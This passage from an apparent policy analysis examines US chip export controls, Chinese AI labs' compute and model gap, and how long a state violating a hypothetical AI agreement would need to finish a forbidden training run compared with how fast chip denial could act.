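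ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese labs can't do much large-scale training on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That seems wrong, because a lab can do the whole training run in Malaysia. The delay would matter if the lab split the run between Malaysia and Shanghai. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

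#### Serving users

Chip shortages first appeared in running models for users. DeepSeek had to restrict outside developers' access to its models soon after R1 came out. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 and admitted within days that it was very slow. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, DeepSeek reportedly postponed its next model to avoid the same problem. Both companies released their models for anyone to download, so foreign hosting services with better chips could run them.

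Chinese labs were still short of computing power in 2026. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that meeting customers' demands used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote a massive amount to research (Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can't beat America without better chips*). By November DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

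Still, use of AI in China grew fast. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, cites a government research institute's estimate that Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as six months earlier. Even if the estimate is somewhat exaggerated, such growth is hard to reconcile with a severe nationwide shortage. More accurately, demand grew faster than supply, and the companies running popular models did not always have the best chips. In 2025, media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run state data centers.

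#### The gap between models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index of general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, include most of the best Chinese models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of its own.

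Other measures disagree about the size of the gap and whether it is growing or shrinking. The US standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026. But Inc. Russia reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap in test scores shrank from about 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent by the autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking and other cyber tasks.

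By late November China's position looked worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for the best American one, and suggested that the gap might reach nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world on the same index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models.

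A change of a few months in any of these numbers means little. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so the measured gap jumps with each release. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the gap also depends on whether the analyst compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it. US labs also keep some of their best models private. A gap of nine months would be within the range since 2023. Evidence so far only weakly supports the prediction that the gap would widen by late 2026.

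### Why the gap stayed small

The lateness of the controls is enough to explain how DeepSeek could train V3 and R1 despite them. DeepSeek bought its A100s before any rule restricted them and its H800s while the rules still allowed them. This timing explains much less about the models of 2026, when chips from that period were a small part of the total.

Leakage and unregulated rental explain much more about the later models. ChinaTalk estimates that together they provided about half of China's computing power, or 1.4 million of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Without them, Chinese buyers would presumably have tried harder to get other chips.

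Some critics of the controls give efficiency more credit for Chinese labs' progress. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find methods their richer American rivals had no need to look for, so the controls may have sped up China's progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) makes a milder case. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and artificially generated data. Kyle Chan told Congress that the focus on efficiency also reflects limited capital and Beijing's priorities.

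RAND's reply is that if scarcity were such a good teacher, small startups would lead the field. American labs can copy efficient methods too, especially since DeepSeek publishes its own. There is also a way to check how much general progress in efficiency can explain. RAND estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A lab with less computing power can therefore match an older model by waiting:

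delay = 8 months × log₂(rival's computing power / own computing power)

If the rest of the world has about six times as much as China and every lab uses its share in the same way, Chinese labs should be about 21 months behind:

8 × log₂(6) ≈ 21 months

A seven-month gap would correspond to less than a twofold disadvantage. This crude model suggests that something besides general algorithmic progress was helping Chinese labs.

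One candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Three US security agencies made similar accusations that month. The House Select Committee on the CCP had earlier concluded that DeepSeek's models benefited from both US models' outputs and restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. The accusers are Moonshot's competitors and a government that wants tighter controls, and none of this evidence shows how many months distillation saved. But distillation would naturally keep a follower a few months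 behind the leader, however many chips the leader had.

The other candidate is that training a single model takes a small part of a lab's chips. If DeepSeek used only 7 percent of its computing power for V3, a shortage could cut deeply into experiments and deployment before it stopped a run of that size. Suppose a lab loses the 30 percent of its computing power that it rents abroad. If it normally spends 60 to 80 percent on deployment and decides to protect all its training and research, its capacity to serve users falls by 38 to 50 percent:

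0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 38%

0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

The lab would lose customers, but it could still train its next model. Training is more like serving users than it was in 2024, because labs now improve models partly by having them generate and check large numbers of answers.

The main reasons for the small gap seem to be leakage and the small share of chips needed for training. Distillation probably also helped. Efficiency mattered a great deal to DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain well why China as a whole stayed close to its rivals, because they could read the same papers.

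### The first reported delays in training

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access tests this explanation because it restricts the largest source of computing power in the table. Signs of disruption appeared within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop.

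Moonshot would be hurt the most by losing access to computing power abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that this six-month interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Capacity inside China could not make up for the loss, and Kimi K4 might be delayed until around the middle of 2027.

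Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, even earlier, in November, but missed that date. The new rule can't explain most of the delay, because the rule came late in the month and existing rentals are still in their grace period. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought the rule could now push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

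All of this comes from a few unnamed people, and the delays attributed to chips are still forecasts. Larger companies are also better protected. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and have priority for the best Chinese ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Beijing could also relieve the shortage by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong. Application companies would hardly be affected, since few of them train their own models (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

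### Chris Miller's split verdict

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), the historian Chris Miller thought that restrictions on chipmaking equipment had severely slowed China's chip industry. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019, it might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. He added that Chinese cloud companies had built almost no AI infrastructure abroad. But he found that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, and he was unsure how much they had limited deployment.

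Supporters of controls would say Miller checked the models too soon. He wrote 21 months after the October 2023 rule, before the two to three years had passed, and he acknowledged that the gap might grow over the next year or two. Some leading Chinese developers were more pessimistic. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap with the United States might actually be widening, and Lin guessed that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

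Critics of the controls can also dispute Miller's judgment about Chinese chipmaking. As evidence that it was weak, he cited a US official's claim that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though many of those contained processors that TSMC had made. Miller also compared SMIC with how it would have performed if it had EUV machines, which depends on how well it would have used them.

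His distinction between training and deployment has still held up fairly well. Another 17 months of evidence strengthened the case that the controls hurt deployment, and the delays forecast for 2027 may still change the conclusion about training.

### The lag for deployment and for training

Deployment is constrained when a leading lab limits or slows its service because it lacks chips. DeepSeek's restriction in early 2025 may be the first case, but it could have been caused by an ordinary surge in demand, like those that disrupted American services. The slow launch of Kimi K2 that July is therefore a safer date. Training is constrained when a major model is delayed by several months, mainly for lack of chips. If Moonshot keeps to its usual schedule, K4 is due in January 2027, so a delay could first become visible then and would be clear by July.

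| Loss | Date | Lag from October 2022 rule | Lag from October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Early 2025 to July 2025 | 28–33 months | 16–21 months |
| Training | January to July 2027, forecast | 51–57 months | 39–45 months |

These estimates are as of early December 2026. The deployment range is reasonably firm. The training range could be too short, because no such loss has been confirmed and Chinese labs may find other chips to rent. It could be too long if Tang was right in January 2026 that the gap was already widening, which would put the loss 39 months after the first rule. The forecast lag for training is two to eight months when measured from the remote-access rule alone, but this applies only to labs like Moonshot that rent most of their chips abroad.

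## How long a training run takes on chips the violator already holds

A violator with 100,000 H100s would need about five months to repeat the largest training run with a published size estimate. Within a day, the same chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. This calculation requires only four numbers, but it leaves out other work that adds to the violator's breakout time.

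### The formula

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 40 percent is a reasonable utilization for a well-run cluster. For a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, the formula gives:

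5×10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 69 hours | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |

DeepSeek's V3 training run provides a rough check on the assumption of 40 percent utilization. At that rate, 2,000 chips would have finished the run's 3×10^24 FLOP in 43 days, but the chip-hours DeepSeek reported come to 58 days on that many chips. That implies a utilization of about 30 percent, which would lengthen the 145-day run to 193 days.

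Lower precision can shorten a run. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that could use 8-bit numbers throughout without harming the model might halve its training time. Precision also explains why the draft agreement's estimate is shorter than the formula's. The agreement allows 16 chips outside monitored facilities because they would need about two years to reach the ceiling, but the formula gives five years at 40 percent of the 16-bit speed. To reach the ceiling in two years, each chip would have to sustain about 10^15 operations per second, or half its 8-bit peak.

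### How large the forbidden run would be

The largest known training run as of 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4 model, which took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. No one has published a comparable estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would take 2.5×10^27 FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost two years.

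The growth is uneven, though. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into improving the model after the main run (Epoch AI). A bigger run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

A violator may not need to match the newest models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Runs that were once exceptional also become routine as data centers grow. By December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee,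 2025).

Better algorithms would also shorten the run. According to Epoch AI, they cut the FLOP needed for a given result about threefold a year, with a plausible range of two to six. At the central rate, a result that took 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025, or 145 days on 100,000 H100s, would take 48 days on the same chips a year later and 16 days after two years. Across the full range, it would take 4 to 36 days after two years.

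An agreement that banned research on better algorithms would slow this decline. The violator could still use what developers had already published, so the calculation should start from the best methods known when the agreement took effect.

### How long developers train in practice

Actual run lengths have been growing. Epoch AI collected 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and whose training time it could estimate. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI expects this trend to reach a practical limit of 8.6 months around May 2027. Working backward from that point at the same rate gives the lengths the trend implies for earlier dates:

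| Date | Implied length of a frontier run |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Under 1 month |
| December 2024 | Nearly 4 months |
| December 2026 | About 7.5 months |

Individual runs vary a lot around the trend. V3's run in 2024 took 58 days, when a run on the trend would have taken three or four months. The data cover only models whose developers disclosed enough to estimate the training time.

Developers have so far built bigger models both by using more chips and by training for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A violator cut off from new chips could only train for longer.

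### The longest run worth doing

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that commercial developers should never train for much more than nine months. They consider a developer with a fixed budget that must finish by a date T and choose a starting date S. If the developer waits, it can buy better chips for the same money, but they will have less time to run.

Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows continuously at rate g, from an initial level H₀. The total computing that each dollar delivers by the deadline is then:

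H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

A short delay raises the speed by a fraction g per year of waiting, and it reduces the remaining time by a fraction 1/(T − S). The total is largest when the gain equals the loss:

g = 1 / (T − S)

The best length L is T − S, so:

L = 1/g

A developer that trains for longer than L will lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and finishes on the same day.

Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, because a developer usually keeps the method it started with until the run is over. A growing budget also rewards waiting. The growth rates add up, so each extra source of progress shortens the best run. With their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues got these results:

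| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The widely cited nine-month figure uses newer growth rates and leaves budgets out. Epoch AI combines the threefold yearly gain from algorithms with growth of 1.35 times a year in the performance a dollar buys. Converted to continuous rates, these give:

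g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

L = 12 / 1.40 ≈ 8.6 months

The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. The date when actual training runs would reach the limit is even less certain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI left budgets out because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run, so it does not have to wait for a bigger budget before starting. But growing budgets still shorten the best run length. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their analysis in which the developer adds chips as money comes in. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length was 10.2 months, compared with more than 14 if budgets were constant, because a longer run would use the many chips added later on an algorithm chosen at the start. With the newer growth rates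 and a budget that triples every year, their equation gives about six and a half months. If the model is right, the limit for a commercial developer is therefore probably between six and nine months.

### The evidence against the model

Developers don't seem to choose run lengths by trading time against better chips. In records of 95 training runs up to 2023, the chip design was on average about two and a half years old, so developers got roughly half the computing power their money could have bought. If they were making this trade, the longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-efficient hardware, but the records showed this pattern in almost no year.

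The model also makes hardware progress smoother than it is. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so a developer that waits three months usually gets the same ones. The developer can also use or rent out its chips after the run, so buying them late is less wasteful than in the model. In practice, commercial developers probably care more about the customers and attention they would lose by releasing an AI model late.

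The longest of the 95 runs took six months. That is consistent with a nine-month limit, but also with many other explanations. The limit is more useful as a rough ceiling on how long a competitive developer's training run will last than as a description of how the developer chooses that length.

### Why an agreement lengthens the limit

The argument depends on rapid progress, which an AI agreement would try to stop. If both growth rates halved, the longest sensible run would double to 17 months. A violator that is denied better chips next year would benefit from delaying a run only if its own algorithms improved.

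| Conditions | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve at recent rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Both improve at half those rates | 0.70 | 17 months |
| No new chips, algorithms improve at the recent rate | 1.10 | 11 months |
| No new chips, algorithms improve at half that rate | 0.55 | 22 months |
| No progress in either | 0 | No limit |

Slow runs on small clusters therefore become more attractive under an agreement. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 289 days, which is slightly too long to be worthwhile at recent rates of progress but easily short enough if the rate halves. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP on the same chips takes four years and makes sense only if progress has almost stopped. If everyone else kept to the agreement, a violator would also have no rival about to release a better model.

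A longer run gives others more time to discover it, so a violator that expects to be caught would rather use as many chips as it can. That number depends on how many are already in its data centers.

### Chips in China and in the largest fleets

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China in April 2026 includes about 1 million in data centers abroad. A foreign government could have those shut down without acting on Chinese territory, so the remaining 1.8 million is the better figure for a breakout.

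Other estimates roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, gives almost 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later count, based on customs records, in which about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. If that count is more accurate, the Chinese total may be considerably higher.

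The chips are spread across many companies and places, so the largest single sites are a better guide to what a violator could do quickly. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 in August. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases that figure on satellite images of buildings and cooling towers, and projects that the site will reach 104,000 in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

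American fleets are much larger. Five US companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, although it rents part of this to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the computing power each developer uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI came first in December 2025 with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. These estimates have wide intervals, with OpenAI's running from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

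The run times below assume 40 percent utilization and that every chip in the row works on the same run.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger site | 81,000 | 36 days | 179 days |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei site | 130,000 | 22 days | 111 days |
| A tenth of the chips in China | 180,000 | 16 days | 80 days |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 site | 1.1 million | 2.6 days | 13 days |
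| OpenAI, everything it uses | 1.74 million | 1.7 days | 8 days |
| All chips in China | 1.8 million | 1.6 days | 8 days |
| Google, everything it owns | 5 million | 14 hours | 3 days |

The rows for whole fleets are theoretical minimum training times. Nobody has shown that a developer can train one model efficiently on all of a country's chips, which are spread over hundreds of buildings and made by several companies. Even at one site, there is also a limit to how far a developer can divide the work of a single training run.

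The single-site rows are more realistic, but they may understate how long training would take on Chinese chips. H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated speed, and ChinaTalk doubts whether Huawei's chips and software reach that speed in practice. At 20 percent utilization, Horinger would need 71 days for 10^26 FLOP and almost a year for 5×10^26.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An analyst should therefore use the holdings on the date an agreement takes effect, which could be several times those in the table.

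### How long a chip stays useful for frontier runs

Chips also lose value as newer ones replace them. Epoch AI measured how long each design stayed in frontier use, from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that had left frontier use, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

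The sample is small, at five designs, and the method has biases in both directions. It overstates lifespans by counting the weeks or months between the end of training and publication. It also leaves out any chip that developers had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because that chip might still be in use. This could understate lifespans by excluding the designs that last longest.

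Developers normally retire a chip from frontier training because newer chips are faster and use less electricity for the same work. A violator that couldn't get newer chips would not have this reason to retire its old ones. At the fault rate Meta recorded for its H100s, about 70 percent of a fleet would still be working after 3.9 years even if nobody repaired the failed chips. The older A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but 100,000 A100s would still finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 92 days.

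The lifespan of 3.9 years is therefore a poor guide to when a violator's chips would become useless. It does suggest how long they would remain competitive with the new chips other countries kept buying, but a violator that only wants to finish one forbidden model doesn't need to stay competitive.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually spend a long time on smaller experiments before they start a large run. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a large amount of computing power to it. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its research and development computing for experiments and other research than for final training runs (Epoch AI).

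Experiments could add months for a developer that has never trained a model of this size. A lab that has just trained a similar model could start almost immediately, and others could copy a method published by DeepSeek or another developer. The draft agreement would also leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, so a violator might do some of the preparation without obviously breaking the ceiling.

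The violator also has to gather its chips. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, so a company like it could almost double its research capacity by shutting down its products. Switching the chips to research is relatively easy if they are already in one data center. If they are scattered, the violator has to move and reconnect them. Chips can take weeks or months after delivery to be put to use in a working cluster, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For Horinger, Epoch AI allows three months to install servers in a completed building, and about two years to construct a new one and bring it into use.

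Faults interrupt the run. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta trained OPT, an earlier language model, on 128 servers, it could not keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time. If 90 percent of the elapsed time went to useful training, a share Meta later exceeded with Llama 3, the 145-day run would take 161 days. An error in the training method is more serious than a broken chip because the developer may have to throw away weeks of work.

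Most developers now follow the main run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards the successful answers. The amount of computing this stage requires varies widely, and outsiders can rarely measure it. Generating the answers depends heavily on memory speed, so chip utilization is likely to be lower than in the main run.

A violator could also skip the main training run by downloading an open-weight model and training it further with reinforcement learning. The draft agreement forbids such training above 10^23 FLOP, but even 10^25 FLOP would take only 29 days on 10,000 H100s.

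The table combines these corrections for a main run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. In the faster case, the chips are already installed and reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many FLOP as the main run. In the slower case, the violator first has to install the chips, and reinforcement learning takes as many FLOP as the main run but at half its utilization. Both cases assume the cluster loses 10 percent of its time to interruptions. The amounts of reinforcement learning are illustrative.

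| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Installing chips | None | 90 days |
| Main run | 29 days | 29 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 days | 58 days |
| Interruptions | 4 days | 10 days |
| Total | About 5 weeks | About 6 months |

Neither total includes time for early experiments or for testing the finished model. With only 10,000 H100s already in place, the faster case would take almost a year.

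## Whether denial can act before the training run ends

Denial can stop a forbidden training run only if it hurts the violator before the run is finished. The test is:

detection delay + lag < breakout time

A violator with 100,000 H100s could train a 10^26 FLOP model in five weeks to six months. In most historical cases, the lag alone was longer than that.

The calculations below allow one month for detection. That may be more than is needed for a site that inspectors already watch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests of a detector that read a data center's power use. For most of the ways an operator might try to conceal training, the detector recognized it in at least three-quarters of five-minute windows. A month may be far too short for a hidden site, or for governments that have the evidence but still have to convince one another.

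### Lags and run times on the same clock

The table counts months from the decision to deny. In the historical cases, that decision is the first ban or listing, and for the training runs, it comes one month after the run starts. The run times cover only the main run, at 40 percent utilization on chips the violator has already installed.

| Months after the decision | Loss from denial | Training run finishes |
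|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s |
| Less than 1 | ZTE stops its main operations | – |
| 3 | Russian car output is down 97 percent | – |
| 4 | – | 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s |
| 5 | Fujian Jinhua's pilot line runs out of materials (forecast) | – |
| 8–9 | – | 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s |
| 18 | Huawei's phone shipments are down 42 percent | – |
| 28–33 | Chinese AI labs run short of chips for serving users | – |
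| 31 | Half of Russia's newest Airbus jets are out of service | – |
| 39 | Huawei has used up its own phone processors | – |
| 47 | – | 5×10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s |
| 51–57 | Chinese AI labs delay a major model (forecast) | – |
| No lasting loss | Russian missile production | – |

The three fastest losses are poor guides to how quickly denial would hurt an AI violator. ZTE stopped partly because it wanted to obey the order and settle, Jinhua's factory was unfinished, and Russia's carmakers lost their foreign partners in the same months. The shortages at Huawei and the Chinese AI labs, which took a year and a half or more, are closer to what a violator would face.

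A government that bans everything important at the first attempt would cause damage sooner than the United States did with Huawei, so the central lag used below starts in August 2020, when the US ban finally covered all advanced chips. The lag is about 24 months, which is how long Huawei's supply of its own processors lasted from that date. A target with less time to stockpile would run out sooner.

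### Why even an instant cut-off may not stop the run

The test overstates what denial can do, because it assumes the run ends when the lag does. That assumption is reasonable for a factory. Huawei needed a new processor for every phone it sold, so its sales had to fall once the processors were gone. But a training run uses the same chips from the first day to the last, so its monthly need in the months-of-cover formula is only the number of chips that fail.

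Suppose all deliveries stop on the first day, the violator has no spares and it repairs nothing. If chips fail at a yearly rate λ, a fleet delivers (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ years of full-strength work in T years. A run that would take t₀ years on a fleet without failures therefore takes:

T = −ln(1 − λt₀) / λ

For a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, this gives:

| Yearly rate of loss | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
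|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 4.0 years |
| 9.1% (Meta's fault rate) | 147 days | 4.9 years |
| 20% (average life of five years) | 151 days | 7.9 years |
| 50% (average life of two years) | 161 days | Never finishes |

An immediate and complete cut-off delays the larger violator by between three days and just over two weeks. The smaller violator might be unable to finish its run. If its chips last two years on average, the whole fleet can deliver at most two years of work at full strength, and the run needs four. Wear therefore matters for long runs on small clusters, which also give other governments the most time to take other action.

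### What a run still needs from outside

Replacement chips are the most obvious need, but the table shows that the larger violator depends little on them. It could also take chips from less urgent work.

The switches, cables and optical parts that connect the chips also fail, but the violator installs them before the run starts and then needs only spares. Many ordinary data centers use similar equipment, so the violator could buy it from many places. Russia was still getting Western network equipment through its neighbors years after it invaded Ukraine. A ban on this equipment would do more to stop a violator from building a new cluster than from using an existing one.

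Withdrawing software support is easy but probably does little damage within a few months. When the supplier stops sending updates and answering questions, the version already installed keeps working. China's smuggled Nvidia chips run without official support, and Huawei's chip designers apparently went on using American design software after their licenses expired. The violator would have to fix bugs itself, which could slow it down if it was using unfamiliar hardware.

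A supplier could do much more if it had already built a lock into the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals for signatories to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, which would let them halt a training run by withholding the keys. Finke assumes that no such system exists, which is also the safer assumption here.

Chips rented abroad are the one input that other governments could cut off during a training run. If the whole run is on rented chips, the host can end it by disconnecting the customer. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027.

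If only some of the chips are abroad, the effect of disconnecting them depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a violator spreads a 145-day run over 70,000 chips at home and 30,000 in Malaysia, and, in the violator's favor, that splitting the run loses no efficiency. If Malaysia disconnects its chips on day 30, the run takes 194 days. If the data center first gets 90 days' grace, the run takes only 155 days.

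The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a 90-day period. A data center that keeps serving restricted Chinese customers without a license after that faces "future export restrictions", according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). That penalty is also a form of denial and has the same weakness, because a data center that already has its chips could keep serving those customers and lose only later deliveries. The rule also let shipments already on their way arrive within 30 days, as WilmerHale noted.

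The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might be able to act sooner. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now considers such rentals to have been illegal since October 2023. This contradicts the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services, so a data center's operator would have a good argument in court. In an emergency, however, the host government's attitude would probably matter more than American law. The United States has some means of influencing that government. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

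### A violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents

This violator needs 145 days for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, so if it is detected after a month, denial would have 115 days to cause a decisive loss. Governments could probably issue the rules in time if they had drafted them beforehand, but those rules would block almost nothing the violator needs.

The result hardly changes if the run goes badly. If utilization is only 20 percent, as it might be on Chinese chips, and faults take up a tenth of the time, the run takes about 320 days, which is still less than half of a 24-month lag.

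A much larger run, of 2.5×10^27 FLOP, would take roughly as long as the 25 months of detection and lag. The violator would need almost 24 months if no chips failed, and about 26 months if chips failed at Meta's rate and were not repaired. Even then, a shortage of new chips would not by itself stop the violator from using the chips it already had.

### A violator with 10,000

The run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes four years on 10,000 H100s, which by the test is long enough for denial to act. If detection took a month and the damage began 24 months later, the violator would be about halfway through the run by then. It might finish a year late, several years late or never, depending on how fast its chips wear out.

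But it could choose a smaller run. It would need 289 days for 10^26 FLOP, and a total ban on replacement chips would add only about 11 days to that at Meta's fault rate. Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-5, as cited by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is 6.6×10^25 FLOP. The violator could repeat a run of that size in just over six months:

6.6×10^25 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 16.5 million seconds ≈ 191 days

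Denial therefore limits how large a model this violator can train. Whether that is enough depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and better algorithms will reduce the size needed to reach that capability. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency used earlier, a result that took 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 5.6×10^25 FLOP after two years, less than GPT-5's total.

### A violator that must first import its chips

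A state with no large stock of chips is in a far weaker position, because it must import chips and have a data center to house them before it can start training. Finke, using Epoch AI's data, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months and that the fastest planned gigawatt site is expected to take 12 months. Four months of construction followed by 145 days of training on 100,000 H100s would take about nine months.

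Now suppose the chips arrive at 25,000 a month. What the violator can do depends on when the deliveries stop:

| Deliveries stop after | H100s received | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25,000 | 19 months |
| 2 months | 50,000 | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 75,000 | 6.3 months |
| 4 months | 100,000 | 4.8 months |

Denial needs to take effect quickly, because a one-month grace period after an early detection would double the violator's fleet and halve the time its training run takes. China's last-minute purchases of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 suggest that deliveries in that final month could be much larger than in an average month.

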